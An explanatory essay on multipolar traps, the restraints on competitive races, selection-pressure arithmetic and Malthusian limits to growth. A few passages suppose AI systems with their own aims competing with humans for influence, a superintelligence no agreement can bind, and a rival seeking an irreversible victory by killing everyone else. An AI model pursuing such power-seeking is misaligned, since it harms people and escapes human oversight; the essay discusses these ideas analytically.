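# The restraints on competitive races and whether technology weakens them

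## What a multipolar trap is and what holds it back

A multipolar trap is a competition in which each of several parties gains by sacrificing something they all value, so they all sacrifice it and none ends up ahead. Clothing makers who cut wages to undersell one another are in such a trap, and so are states that buy missiles because their neighbours do. The best-known account of the idea is *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), by the American psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. By tradition, Moloch is an ancient god whose worshippers gave him their children in exchange for victory in war. Alexander took the name from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and uses it for the incentives that keep producing results nobody wants.

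In his account, a trap begins when a competition rewards some quality and competitors get a chance to gain more of it by giving up something else they value. Those who take the chance prosper, and those who refuse fall behind and die out. Once every survivor has made the sacrifice, their relative positions are roughly what they were before, but each is worse off. The same can then happen to the next value, and the next, until the competitors have nothing left to give up.

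Most of what people value still exists, so something has interrupted the process. A restraint is anything that stops a multipolar trap before competitors have sacrificed everything they can. Alexander names four restraints and argues that advancing technology weakens them.

### A lake with a thousand fish farms

Alexander's most exact example comes from *[REPOST] The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017), an older text he reposted with a warning that it no longer fully reflected his views. A thousand identical fish farms share a lake, each owned by a different company and earning $1,000 a month. Each farm's waste lowers every farm's income, including its own, by $1 a month, so if all of them pollute, none earns anything. A filter that removes a farm's waste costs $300 a month to run, so if every company runs one, each farm earns $700.

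One owner, Steve, then switches his filter off. He saves $300, loses $1 to his own waste and earns $999, while everyone else drops to $699. His neighbours notice and copy him. If *d* is the number of farms without a filter, a farm without one earns 1,000 − *d* dollars and a farm with one earns 700 − *d*:

| Farms without a filter | Income of a farm with a filter | Income of a farm without one |
|---|---|---|
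| 0 | $700 | – |
| 1 | $699 | $999 |
| 300 | $400 | $700 |
| 400 | $300 | $600 |
| 1,000 | – | $0 |

An owner who switches off his filter gains $299 a month, whatever the others do. The other 999 owners lose $1 each, so the owners' combined income falls by $700 a month for each filter switched off. Past 300 defections, even the defectors earn less than the $700 they had at the start, but any owner who switched back on alone would lose another $299. Steve, who regrets his decision once 400 filters are off, proposes a pact. Everyone signs except a man called Mike, who now earns $999, and owners start switching off again. Alexander's solution is for Steve to declare himself King of the Lake and threaten force against anyone without a filter. Splitting the lake into private parcels would not help, since the waste drifts across the boundaries.

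The trap exists only if a filter costs more than the harm a farm does to itself ($1) and less than the harm that all the farms together do to each one ($1,000). On a lake with only 200 such farms, owners who never filtered would earn $800 each and would be right not to buy filters.

### Related problems

Economists and game theorists already had several names for such problems. In the prisoner's dilemma, two prisoners who cannot talk each do better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had kept silent. The fish farms are a prisoner's dilemma with a thousand players, and Alexander puts the two-player version first on his list of traps. The standard dilemma ends after one choice, whereas competitors in a multipolar trap go on to sacrifice the next value. A multipolar trap can also operate without anyone choosing. Alexander imagines rats on an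 island where the population has grown until food is short. A sect that gives up art to spend more time looking for food loses slightly fewer of its young in each generation, and eventually the artists die out without any of them deciding to stop making art.

He opens the essay with a country whose citizens must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and join in killing anyone who disobeys or fails to enforce the rule. Everyone hates the rule but obeys it. This case falls outside the definition above because the shocks give nobody an edge over anybody else. The remedy also differs, because citizens who all stopped on the same day would have no reason to start again, while fish farmers who all switched on their filters would each have a reason to switch them off the next morning.

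A tragedy of the commons requires a shared resource that its users deplete. *A Public Ownership Resolution of the Tragedy of the Commons* (Roemer, 1989) describes fisherfolk on a commonly owned lake, where each extra hour of fishing yields less because fewer fish remain, and each person plans his own hours by taking everyone else's as given. Alexander's real-world example is the collapse of the northern cod fishery off Canada, where none of the fishermen wanted to catch less, because competitors would catch the fish instead. Many multipolar traps involve no such resource, as when clothing makers cut wages.

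Externalities are a broader category still. *[REPOST] The Non-Libertarian FAQ* defines an externality as an accidental effect of a trade on people outside it, and gives the example of a man who sells his house to a careless wasp farmer, whose wasps harm the neighbours. Each farm that turns off its filter imposes an externality on the 999 other farms on the lake. The wasp farmer also imposes one on the neighbours, but they gain nothing by keeping wasps of their own, so there is no race.

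The idea closest to a multipolar trap is the economist Robert Frank's positional arms race. A positional good is one whose value depends heavily on how much of it other people have. In *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (2005), Frank writes that most people would choose a 3,000-square-foot house where others have 2,000 over a 4,000-square-foot house where others have 6,000. But most would choose four weeks of holiday where others have six over two weeks where others have one. Housing is therefore more positional than leisure, and Frank concludes that people work too much in order to buy too much house. One household's gain in rank is another's loss, so the extra spending cancels out, as it does when two states arm against each other. The outline *Robert Frank (2008) on Positional Externalities* (2015) compares this to a many-player prisoner's dilemma, which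 the players could escape through an enforceable contract such as an arms-control treaty.

Frank's theory predicts a race for larger houses only if people care more about their rank in housing than in leisure. If they cared equally about both, the pleasure of having a larger house than the neighbours would be offset by the pain of having shorter holidays. In *Econ Journal Watch*, Kashdan and Klein call it a shaky assumption that leisure is much less positional than the things Frank would tax. As evidence from behaviour, Frank notes that the median new American house grew from under 1,600 square feet in 1980 to over 2,100 in 2001, more than twice the growth that standard theories predicted from incomes. This suggests that something besides income contributed to the growth, but it does not prove that the cause was concern about rank.

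A household in Frank's race stops bidding when more rank is no longer worth the leisure it must give up, and having a small house does not eliminate anyone. The race wastes a lot but leaves most values in place. A multipolar trap in Alexander's full sense also eliminates those who refuse to compete. One of Frank's own examples, recounted by a reviewer in Commonweal, works this way too. Bull elks with the largest antlers usually win the cows, but large antlers catch in trees and leave every bull more vulnerable. A bull with smaller antlers would be safer but would leave few calves. The fish farms differ from Frank's cases in another way, because Steve's extra $299 is worth having even if he never compares himself with anyone.

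### Intense and weak competition

Alexander gives fourteen examples and divides them by the strength of the competition. The ten intense ones are:

- the prisoner's dilemma
- an auction whose rules can lead bidders to pay ten dollars for one
- the fish farms
- the rats
- sweatshops
- families who need two incomes to bid for houses near good schools
- the spread of agriculture at the expense of hunting and gathering
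- arms races
- cancer cells
- jurisdictions that undercut one another's taxes and regulations

He holds that in these traps, whoever keeps a value that makes them less competitive loses to those who drop it, and that the competition ends at subsistence, the income at which a population only just replaces itself.

The other four traps are weak, usually because social stigma or another outside force limits the competition. Employers hire based on which college an applicant attended, so students go whether or not they learn anything. A scientist who alone adopted stricter statistical standards would publish fewer striking results than her rivals. Officials protect corporate subsidies because they fear losing donors, and members of Congress favor their own districts at the country's expense. These traps waste money and effort every year without driving anyone to subsistence, and no participant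 can stop the waste alone.

The sorting is rough, because in several of the ten intense cases competitors lost one value and then stopped. Alexander puts military spending at 5 to 30 percent of a large country's budget, which is a heavy cost but leaves the country far above subsistence. A family with two jobs has lost time at home and some financial security but has kept much else. These cases fit the definition of a trap, but they are poor evidence that traps continue until competitors have lost everything else they value.

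### Earlier versions of the idea

The worry about the end point is much older than Alexander's essay. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population tends to grow until it presses on the food supply, and Alexander treats the Malthusian case as the model for his other cases. In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the idea to minds that people could copy. He wrote that art, friendship and play were useful to our ancestors, but that future competition might favor nothing except repetitive work. As a remedy, he proposed a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the top. In 2009 the economist Robin Hanson called the present a "dream time", a short age of plenty in which people can keep beliefs and habits that do nothing for their survival.

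Kaj Sotala's *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012) comes closest to Alexander's argument. It starts from a 1967 experiment in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman put viral RNA in a dish with the raw materials it needed to copy itself, then repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh dish. The RNA no longer had to build a protein coat or do anything but replicate, and the strands that copied fastest took over. After 74 generations, a genome of 4,500 bases had shrunk to 220. Sotala fears the same for people. He argues that human traits remain useful only because of constraints, such as our inability to merge minds or duplicate the best workers, and that technology removes constraints. The analogy supports the claim that selection discards what has become useless. It is weaker evidence of how fast this happens, since RNA in a dish has no institutions and faces no rival pressures. Sotala's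 constraints correspond to only one of Alexander's four restraints, the physical one.

### The four restraints

A competitor that has more than it needs to survive can use these spare resources for things that bring no competitive advantage. Spare resources lower the pressure to compete for as long as they last. For example, animals that find a dead whale on the sea floor face less competition for food until the meat is gone.

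Physical limits rule out some moves. A slave-owner who starves his slaves gets less work out of them, so cruelty becomes unprofitable before it reaches its worst.

Competitors must satisfy customers and voters to win, a restraint Alexander calls utility maximization. A coffee plantation loses buyers if its quality falls too far and loses pickers if its wages do.

Coordination is an agreement among competitors and a means of enforcing it. It changes the payoffs. On the lake, a $300 fine for running without a filter would turn Steve's $299 gain into a $1 loss.

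Alexander calls the first three "bad reasons" and coordination the one good reason, but does not explain why. He probably means that the first three protect human values as a by-product and stop doing so when circumstances change, whereas people who coordinate are protecting something on purpose. He can hardly mean that the three are worthless, since he counts making competition serve customers and citizens among civilization's greatest advances.

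### The argument in premises

Alexander does not number his steps, but the argument comes to this:

1. Intense competition strips away every value that competitors can trade for an edge.
2. Four restraints are what stops it: spare resources, physical limits, the need to satisfy customers and voters, and coordination.
3. Advancing technology weakens each of the four.
4. Therefore the stripping will resume and will go on until nothing is left to trade.

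He supports the third premise by pointing to drugs and machines that overcome the body's limits, copied minds that would multiply until they had used up any surplus, robots that make human workers unnecessary, and a superintelligence too powerful for anyone to hold to an agreement. He also concedes that the internet makes it easier for people to organise and that technology has so far provided spare resources. The premise is therefore a forecast about very advanced technology, and the record to date does not establish it.

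Even if technology weakens the restraints, they may still hold. On the lake, a single enforced rule is enough, however poor the farmers are and whatever their customers think. The stripping resumes in a given competition only if every restraint that applies becomes too weak to stop it.

The essay also doesn't show that the list in the second premise is complete. Decency is an obvious candidate for a fifth entry. The reply *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* calls Alexander too pessimistic because he seems to assume that people are 100 percent selfish, when 95 percent would be enough to change the outcome. The fish farm example can be used to test this claim. Suppose 95 percent selfish means that an owner values a dollar in someone else's pocket at five cents in his own. He then counts the harm to the other 999 owners as about $50, against a gain of $299, so he still switches off his filter. He would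 have to value other people's dollars at about thirty cents to keep it on. Some people do care that much about their neighbours, so the objection has force wherever owners are free to choose and can live with the lower income. It has less force where owners who refuse to compete would be ruined. A kind clothing maker who raises wages while his rivals do not goes bankrupt, which removes a kind owner from the industry.

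That answer assumes competition fierce enough to bankrupt him. The first premise depends on the same assumption, but Alexander writes only of "sufficiently intense" competition and gives no measure of how intense that is.

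## How strong competition must be to destroy what people value

Biologists measure the intensity of a competition by comparing how fast the competitors multiply, and the same measure works for religious communities or firms. Suppose that some members of a population keep a value that slows their growth in numbers, as the artistic rats did, and that the others have dropped it. If a group of droppers leaves 100 descendants in the next generation, an equally large group of keepers leaves 100 × (1 − *s*), where the fraction *s* is the selection pressure against the value. At *s* = 0.01 the keepers leave 99 descendants, and at *s* = 0.1 they leave 90.

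### How long a costly value lasts

The keepers' odds are their number divided by the number of everyone else. Selection multiplies these odds by (1 − *s*) in every generation, so after *n* generations:

odds = starting odds × (1 − *s*)ⁿ

If keepers fall from 99 percent of the population to 1 percent, their odds fall from 99:1 to 1:99, a factor of 99 × 99, or 9,801. This takes ln 9,801 ÷ −ln(1 − *s*) generations. The table gives the result for several values of *s*, first for generations of 25 years and then for a population that copies itself every week.

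| *s* | Generations from 99% to 1% | At 25 years each | At one week each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9,186 | 230,000 years | 176 years |
| 0.01 | 914 | 23,000 years | 17.5 years |
| 0.1 | 87 | 2,200 years | 20 months |
| 0.5 | 13 | 330 years | 3 months |

Alexander's first premise therefore requires much less than ferocious competition. A one percent disadvantage is enough if it lasts for enough generations. That would take 23,000 years for human beings, more than twice as long as anyone has farmed, but less than two decades for something copied weekly. The selection pressure is the same in both cases, so technology can speed up selection without strengthening it.

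The speed matters because people who want to protect a value still work at human speed. Five years, the time a parliament might take to pass a law, is only a fifth of a human generation, and the keepers' share hardly changes, but it is 260 generations for copies made weekly. At *s* = 0.1, keepers who started at 99 percent would be fewer than one in a billion by the time the law passed.

The decline is also easy to miss at the start. At *s* = 0.01, the keepers' share takes 229 generations to fall from 99 to 91 percent, then another 228 to reach 50 percent. With human generations, a value could be under steady pressure for more than 5,000 years while nine in ten people still held it.

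All these figures assume that *s* stays constant and that children always keep or drop the value as their parents did. But people often take up values from teachers, friends and books instead. If a fraction *m* of the droppers' children adopt the value in each generation, and no keeper's child abandons it, the keepers' share settles at *m*/*s*. With *s* = 0.01 and *m* = 0.005, that is half the population. Once *m* is as large as *s*, the keepers' share stops falling. If keepers' children abandon the value, the keepers' share ends up lower, as happens to high-fertility sects that cannot retain their young.

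A trait's *s* also depends on its environment. Eyes help a fish that lives in daylight, but in a dark cave they only use up energy, and *Technology will destroy human nature* estimates that cave fish lose their sight within a few thousand years at most. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria, but two copies cause sickle-cell disease. Where malaria is common, the protection can outweigh the risk of disease, but elsewhere the gene brings only the risk. A value can likewise be an advantage in one setting and a disadvantage in another, even if the value itself stays the same.

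A group can also lose share without dying out. Suppose the keepers grow by one percent per generation and the droppers by about two percent. After 914 generations the keepers are only one percent of the population, but there are nearly 9,000 times as many of them as at the start. They will have lost most of their influence, but possibly nothing else. Selection reduces their numbers only when the whole population reaches a limit on its size, as the rats did on their island.

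### Spiegelman's RNA

Spiegelman's viral RNA, which Kaj Sotala used as his model for the human future, is an extreme case of this process. It shrank from 4,500 bases to 220, a loss of 95 percent. The 74 generations this took were probably 74 transfers to a fresh dish, since the strands copied themselves many times in each dish.

Selection very strongly favored short strands. If copying time is proportional to length, a strand of 220 bases can double about twenty times while the original strand doubles once, so one short strand would become roughly a million while one original became two. Human competitors almost never differ by nearly that much.

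The faster strands won because they made up a larger share of each sample that Spiegelman transferred. Scarcity did not drive the loss, since each transfer gave the RNA a new supply of materials. Abundant resources will therefore not protect a burdensome trait if some competitors use them to copy themselves faster than others do.

The RNA experiment doesn't show whether the things people value are a handicap in this sense. The strands lost their instructions for making a protein coat because a coat had no use in the dish. In the wild, a virus without one would have trouble getting from cell to cell. The strands kept the 220 bases, presumably because they could not copy themselves with fewer. A reader of Sotala's essay mentioned a similar result in Tierra, Thomas Ray's computer simulation of self-copying programs, where a carefully written program quickly shrank, then shrank further once parasites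 had evolved. As the reader pointed out, the programs had nothing to do except reproduce, so their shrinking destroyed nothing of value. Applying either result to people requires showing separately that friendship or art has become as useless to them as a protein coat was to the strands in the dish.

### Competition that falls short of perfect

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that pessimists overestimate how fierce ordinary competition is. In *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019), he argues that their despair comes from tacitly assuming perfect competition, in which many sellers offer an identical product, buyers know everything relevant, anyone can enter or leave the market, and moving goods costs nothing. Few real markets come close to meeting these conditions. In one that did, the price would fall to the cost of producing one more unit, so a clothing maker who paid an extra dollar in wages per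 shirt would lose a dollar on each one and soon close.

Mowshowitz reviews Alexander's fourteen examples and finds that most have stopped well short of disaster. Dollar auctions have not taken over the internet. Local governments regularly pass rules that businesses dislike, and some foragers survived the spread of farming. Scientists have begun to challenge one another's poor statistics and raise their standards.

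Perfect competition would eliminate kinder firms within months, but imperfect competition can take centuries. Suppose that ordinary firms in an industry earn 10 percent a year on their capital and reinvest all of it. A kinder group spends a fifth of its profit on better wages, so it grows by 8 percent a year. None of the kinder firms goes bankrupt, but the group's share of the industry falls, with *s* at about 0.018 a year. That share would take about 500 years to fall from 99 percent to 1 percent. Very few industries remain recognisable for that long, and customers, laws and production methods would all change in the meantime.

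So the first premise does not strictly need perfect competition, but without it we can infer little from the premise about any period a planner could care about. The arithmetic also weakens Mowshowitz's argument, because his list describes the present, and a value in the early stages of a slow decline would look as healthy as one under no pressure.

Better evidence for his side comes from the past. He remarks that people had a great deal of value in their lives even before they escaped the Malthusian trap. People have farmed for about 10,000 years, or 400 generations, and most farmers in that time lived not far above subsistence. If music had reduced the growth of musical families by a tenth in each generation, and had passed only from parent to child, it would have all but vanished within 87 generations. For a majority to be musical after 400 generations, the reduction could not have been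 much more than one percent per generation. Either music barely slowed family growth, or it brought an advantage that made up for the loss, or people learned it from one another faster than selection removed it. Any of these would explain why competition stopped short of eliminating music, but none is guaranteed to last, as the cave fish show.

Mowshowitz also makes the bolder claim, which he admits he has yet to justify, that giving up something of value is almost never more efficient, and that people do it so that others will notice. An employee who stays at her desk until ten at night may get nothing more done, yet win promotion for her devotion. If that is typical, the pressure comes from the people watching rather than from the work. The office would then resemble Alexander's country of electric shocks more than the fish farms, because if everyone went home at six, the firm would lose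 nothing and no fines would be needed to keep it that way.

Mowshowitz concedes that his reassurance fails against artificial general intelligence or any other very powerful optimising process, because the harder something optimises for one goal, the more resources it takes from everything else. His argument therefore does not refute Alexander's forecast about very advanced technology. He objects to treating that forecast as a description of ordinary life.

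### Foresight

The critic who thought that 95 percent selfishness would be enough to change the outcome also argues that evolution is a poor model for business. Evolution cannot prepare a species for a coming meteorite, but managers can foresee a shortage and prepare for it, learn from other firms, and recognise a ruinous contest while they are still in it. They also deal with the same people repeatedly, which gives them a reason to behave well.

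By one founder's account, many of PayPal's early staff worked 100-hour weeks to beat Elon Musk's company X.com, though the long hours made them somewhat less productive. In early 2000 both sides came to fear that a financial crash would ruin them before either could win. Unlike rats, they could negotiate an end to their competition, and in March they agreed to merge as equals.

But the two companies escaped by ending the competition between them, which took a single negotiation. A thousand fish farmers would find that much harder. Steve understood what would happen if everyone on his lake switched off their filters, but he still gained $299 by switching off his own. Foresight helps only where competitors can use it to reach an agreement, or where a sacrifice would harm the firm that makes it.

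Foresight can even make the sacrifice spread faster. Rats that make no art have to be born and then outbreed the rest, whereas Steve's neighbours only had to notice his income and copy him. An industry can drop a value in a season because its managers are good at learning from one another.

### Competing now and spending later

A deeper objection is that selection acts on what competitors do rather than what they want, and competitors who want very different things may behave the same way for a long time. Paul Christiano's *Why might the future be good?* (2013) develops this argument. Suppose one person wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of himself. Both need to survive, gather resources and defend them. If the first immediately used all her resources to create happy people, the second would overrun her. So she does better by competing as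 hard as he does and using her share to create happy people later.

On this view, selection favours patience over selfishness. Patient investors earn higher returns and end up with more of the wealth, whatever they mean to do with it. Christiano, who works on AI alignment, expects the people who care now about what the world will be like in a thousand years to have the most influence over it then.

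Christiano gives two reasons why history looks so different. Animals, including humans, rarely work backwards from a distant goal, so evolution could make them spread only by giving them a desire to spread. And people cannot pass on their values intact. Children form their own, and a charitable foundation must keep hiring staff, who gradually pull it towards the values of the population they come from. Machines whose goals a designer could copy exactly would have neither weakness. If Christiano is right, the technology that shortens generations could also preserve a value across them.

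*The strategy-stealing assumption* puts the point in terms of shares, citing an argument by Jessica Taylor. Suppose AI systems with their own aims control 1 percent of the world's resources and humans control 99 percent. The humans could split into 99 groups, each of which gathers influence as effectively as the AI systems do. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI systems, so humans should keep their 99 percent. In the selection formula, *s* is zero because all the competitors behave alike.

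Carl Shulman describes a case in which keeping a value puts a competitor at almost no disadvantage. Two civilisations set out to colonise the universe with probes that build more probes. The Locusts care only about expanding. The Eudaimonians want happy lives, but they expand at nearly full speed until they reach the most distant galaxies they can, and only then pursue happiness. Their probes must carry an extra instruction to make this switch. Because a probe already needs a vast store of information, Shulman guesses that the instruction might increase that store by a billionth and slow the probe by a trillionth. The Eudaimonians would then be a hundredth of a light-year behind when the Locusts had travelled ten billion light-years.

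Given unlimited time, even that handicap would be fatal. But if it amounted to an *s* of one trillionth, a billion generations would reduce the Eudaimonians' odds by only a tenth of a percent. The race would also end, because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach. And computers can compare redundant copies of the instruction and correct errors, so the instruction would mutate far less than genes do. Robin Hanson accepted the argument on the condition that the colonists have enough foresight and self-control to wait. Shulman answered that it would be easier to program self-control into a probe than to find it in a human.

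Both arguments assume that a competitor who keeps its values can match the best strategy. A commenter on Christiano's essay asked why anyone should expect this. Christiano replied that a rival unable to reason about the future would be weak in the long run, unless it first won an irreversible victory, such as by killing everyone else. That is a large exception, because a competitor with a short-lived advantage has a strong incentive to seek such a victory. The commenter answered that the first agents people manage to build with stable values and long horizons might still be too inefficient to survive against agents of other designs.

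Some values may survive competition better than others. Patience protects aims for the distant future, but Christiano expects people's preferences about what happens to themselves to die out. He is hopeful because the wishes people express for the far future tend to be generous. But fanatics can be just as patient as generous people. *Should we expect the future to be good*, a critique of his argument, concludes that too many unknown factors will interact for anyone to put a precise probability on a good outcome.

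### Values that cannot wait

Copying the winning strategy preserves a value only if people can postpone pursuing it without losing it. Parents who both take jobs to afford a house near a good school can save the money they earn, but when their daughter is thirty, they cannot get back the evenings they missed when she was four. A coffee grower who clears the last habitat of a rare bird cannot use the profits to bring the bird back.

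The strategy also fails when the value lies in how someone competes. A candidate who wants honest politics gives that up by lying to win office, even if he is honest afterwards. A clothing maker who cares about her workers may plan to pay them well once she has beaten her rivals, but until then they live on what she pays now. The fish farmers have an even worse problem. If all thousand owners pollute now and plan to pay for clean water out of their profits, none of them will earn the money to do it.

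Postponing a value preserves it only if the postponement eventually ends. The Eudaimonians can stop postponing happiness once the last reachable galaxy is taken, because a faster rival then has nothing left to take. Even then, they could spend resources on happiness only if they did not need them all for defence. Competition between firms has no such end point. Whenever a firm begins to spend its profits on something other than growth, rivals that keep reinvesting start to gain on it, and *s* is once again above zero.

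## Spare resources

Spare resources can restrain competition even without agreements or kindness. Alexander illustrates this with the deep sea, where food is scarce and most animals live by eating or parasitizing one another. Occasionally a dead whale sinks to the bottom, and the few creatures that find it first have more food than they could want. Then others arrive, the fastest breeders multiply, and once the meat is gone the survivors return to scarcity. Alexander thinks humanity is now in a similar temporary period of plenty, which is why people can spend time on art, philosophy and love without losing everything to rivals who don't.

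His artistic rats show how it works. Suppose a family of rats needs 100 units of food to raise a full litter, and making art takes time in which the family could have found 10 units. On a crowded island where a family can find at most 100 units, the artists get only 90 and some of their young starve. On an empty island where a family can find 200, the artists get 190 and raise as many young as anyone else, so there is no selection pressure against art.

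This protection depends on a limit: rats with a full litter cannot turn extra food into more young. Spiegelman's RNA had no such limit, so abundance did not protect the longer strands. The protection is also temporary, because full litters eventually fill the island.

### Hanson's dream time

Alexander borrows his name for the present age from Robin Hanson's *This is the Dream Time* (2009). Hanson's argument has five steps:

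1. Income per head has been rising only because total income has grown faster than population.
2. Total income cannot keep growing at such rates, because there are only so many atoms within reach.
3. Some groups, such as the Hutterites, keep having large families in rich countries. If people remain free to choose how many children they have, such groups will eventually grow faster than the economy.
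4. Income per head will then fall until most people live near subsistence, unless a strong central power prevents it.
5. People that poor cannot afford costly mistakes, so they will again behave in ways that help them survive and reproduce.

Wealth lets people live long and happily while acting on beliefs that would have ruined their ancestors. Hanson calls such beliefs delusions, and his examples include spending on medicine that makes nobody healthier and having far fewer children than one could afford. Besides wealth, he points to causes such as rapid change and the skill of professional storytellers.

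Alexander would describe much of what Hanson calls delusion as human values. They also differ over how bad the end of the dream time would be. Hanson expects our descendants to be "basically happy" near subsistence, though he does not argue for this in the essay. He adds that people alive now may make a few choices, for example about nuclear weapons, that permanently change what their descendants can do. A temporary surplus could therefore matter long after it is gone if people used it to build a lasting restraint.

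### The Malthusian model

Economists can write the relation between technology, population and income as:

income per head = *A*(*X*/*N*)ᵅ

Here *A* is the level of technology, *X* is the amount of fixed resources such as land, and *N* is the number of people. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly crowding reduces income per person. If α is 1/3, doubling the population leaves each person with half as much land and 21 percent less income.

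If technology grows at a rate *g*ᴀ and population at a rate *n*, income per head grows at *g*ᴀ − α*n*, so it holds steady when *n* equals *g*ᴀ/α. When α is 1/3, technology that improves by 1 percent a year can support population growth of 3 percent a year without lowering income per head. When α is 2/3, it can support only 1.5 percent.

Malthus added that population growth depends on income. When people eat better, more of their children survive, so any income above subsistence makes the population grow. If an invention doubles *A* once and nothing further improves, income per head doubles at first, then falls as the population grows. With α at 1/3, the gain is gone once the population has grown eightfold, since the cube root of eight is two.

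If technology keeps improving, income settles slightly above subsistence, at the level where population grows at the rate *g*ᴀ/α. Slow progress therefore increases the population but hardly raises income. The model produces lasting wealth only if technology improves too fast for population growth to offset, or if people stop having more children as they get richer.

### Incomes before industry

People disagree about whether pre-industrial societies lived near subsistence. In the comments on *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, an essay by the computer engineer Wei Dai, one participant said there was little evidence that most past societies had been close to the limit. Another replied that income per head had grown at a rate of almost zero for a million years, as Malthusian theory predicts.

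A growth rate near zero cannot settle this, because income that rose from subsistence to ten times subsistence over a million years would have grown by only about 0.0002 percent a year. A third participant objected that Tuscany did not return to its 1350 peak until 1850, which is hard to explain if people quickly fill whatever room they have.

*Modeling the Pre-Industrial Roots of Modern Super-Exponential Population Growth* gives the Malthusian side some support. Its model fits historical population estimates best when world population starts only slightly below carrying capacity, the number of people the land can support with existing methods. In the model, carrying capacity begins to rise faster than population around 1500. But the model is fitted to numbers of people, and two populations close to their food limits may still differ in housing, tools or clean water.

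German records show a country leaving the Malthusian pattern. According to *From Malthusian Disequilibrium to the Post-Malthusian Era*, bad harvests no longer caused national deaths to exceed births after 1814, and the long-term link between wages and births also disappeared. Population growth doubled, from 0.4 to 0.8 percent a year. Yet real wages neither rose nor fell over the long run between 1816 and 1870. The study infers that technology was improving just fast enough to offset population growth (*g*ᴀ = α*n*), so all the progress went into supporting more people. If α was 1/3, this took progress of about 0.27 percent a year.

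The historian Bret Devereaux accepts Malthus's logic but objects to how people use it. In *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), he complains that readers dismiss any difference between Roman and Spartan living standards because they think the population of a better society would soon grow until people were equally miserable. He answers that "soon" can mean many centuries. Farming reached Britain only about 6,500 years ago, and much of the American Great Plains was still grazing land 150 years ago. New crops, trade, mills or a less greedy government could create what he calls headroom, and a plague, an invasion or another invention often came before the population had used it up.

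The model supports Devereaux on timing. At 0.4 percent a year, the German rate before the 1810s, a population takes about 520 years to grow eightfold and cancel a doubling of technology, which is longer than many states have lasted. His observation that world population never stopped growing is weaker evidence, because the model also predicts steady growth, with income only a little above subsistence, when technology slowly improves.

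He also points out that people at the food limit can still live better than their ancestors. A peasant who eats 3,000 calories a day may live in a mud hut with no pottery, or under a tiled roof with good pottery and water from an aqueduct. When farming improves, some people no longer need to farm and can make other things, though elites often put them to work on wars and monuments instead. This matters for Alexander's argument because a comfort that neither feeds children nor takes food from them can survive even when the population has no spare food.

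A more basic challenge is that *A* may depend on *N*. The Danish economist Ester Boserup argued that a growing population gives farmers a reason to invest more labour in the land. *Time, scarcity, and abundance* describes this effect but adds that poor farmers may be unable to pay for improvements or take the risk, and may have no way to get a surplus to market. *The big challenges in modeling human and environmental well-being* credits Lee with the first dynamic model to include both crowding and the stimulus to invention.

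Suppose each 1 percent of population growth brings φ percent of technological growth. In the formula, income per head then changes at a rate of (φ − α)*n*. Population growth raises income per head if φ is greater than α and lowers it if φ is smaller. The two seem to have been equal in Germany after 1816. The theory doesn't require this, and φ must eventually shrink if people run out of useful things to discover.

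### Physical limits to growth

Hanson's forecast depends on the claim that discovery must run out, which he defends with arithmetic. Hanson (2009), in *Limits to growth*, started with ten billion people, an average income about twenty times subsistence and a world economy that doubles every fifteen years. In ten thousand years, the economy would double 667 times and grow by a factor of about 10²⁰⁰. Our galaxy has about 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support the equivalent of 10¹⁴⁰ people at today's standard of living. The arithmetic is correct, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* (2017), which quotes it, adds that the economy would reach the equivalent of one such person per atom in only 3,000 years.

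Hanson's figures for growth over a million years are less consistent. *This is the Dream Time* has income doubling once a century, for total growth by a factor of about 10³⁰⁰⁰. His later book *The Age of Em*, as quoted in Business Insider's *Futurist economist predicts permanent slowdown within one million years*, gives the same factor for growth at the last century's rates. Those rates, with a doubling every fifteen years, would give about 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰, so the error understates his case.

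Energy use would reach a ceiling sooner. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports calculations by the physicist Tom Murphy, who assumed that energy use grows by 2.3 percent a year, or tenfold per century. At that rate, people would need to cover all the Earth's land with solar panels in under 350 years, capture the sun's whole output within 1,350 years and capture the output of every star in the galaxy within 2,500 years, which is too little time to cross the galaxy.

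In a 2009 Econlib post, the economist Bryan Caplan objected that economics is about value rather than matter. If people accept vivid virtual goods as substitutes for real ones, a shortage of atoms need not stop them from getting what they want. In another 2009 Econlib post, he imagined a universe with one inhabitant and an excellent virtual reality machine, in which anything the inhabitant thinks of happens. He asked why we should not say that this person's standard of living is infinitely higher than ours.

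Holden Karnofsky's reply, in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, tries to show how much value this would take. At 2 percent growth, the economy would be worth several of today's world economies per atom in 8,200 years, which is also correct. Karnofsky supposes that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year. He then imagines a year made entirely of such seconds, and a person living that year for every atom in the galaxy. Growth of 2 percent would pass even this in about 9,000 years. (Karnofsky's own figure is 9,150, partly because he uses ten times too many seconds in a year.)

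He admits this is not a proof, since nobody knows how much value a mind could experience. *The Age of Em* also limits its claim to minds with a "human-like" psychology. But anyone who expects growth to continue for ten thousand years must explain why experiences would keep improving at the same percentage rate when physics limits the computing power that produces them. The economist Tyler Cowen found another weakness in Caplan's reply. Virtual people might be the easiest people to produce, so the technology that makes virtual luxuries cheap could also create more people to claim them.

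The computer scientist Nick Szabo thought a ceiling based on the number of atoms was too low. He estimated that if engineers could convert the sun's protons and neutrons into photons, the photons could store about 10⁹⁷ bits, or about 10⁴⁰ bits for each atom in the sun. Nobody knows how to do this, and it may be impossible. Even if it worked, raising the ceiling by a factor of 10⁴⁰ would allow only another 2,000 years of growth if it doubled every fifteen years. Szabo concluded that as long as competition to reproduce continued, the conversion would only delay the Malthusian limit.

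Expansion into space has the same difficulty. If settlers spread at the speed of light through evenly scattered matter, the volume they reached and the resources in it would grow with the cube of time, which is a yearly growth rate of 3/*t* after *t* years. That is 0.3 percent a year after a thousand years and 0.03 percent after ten thousand.

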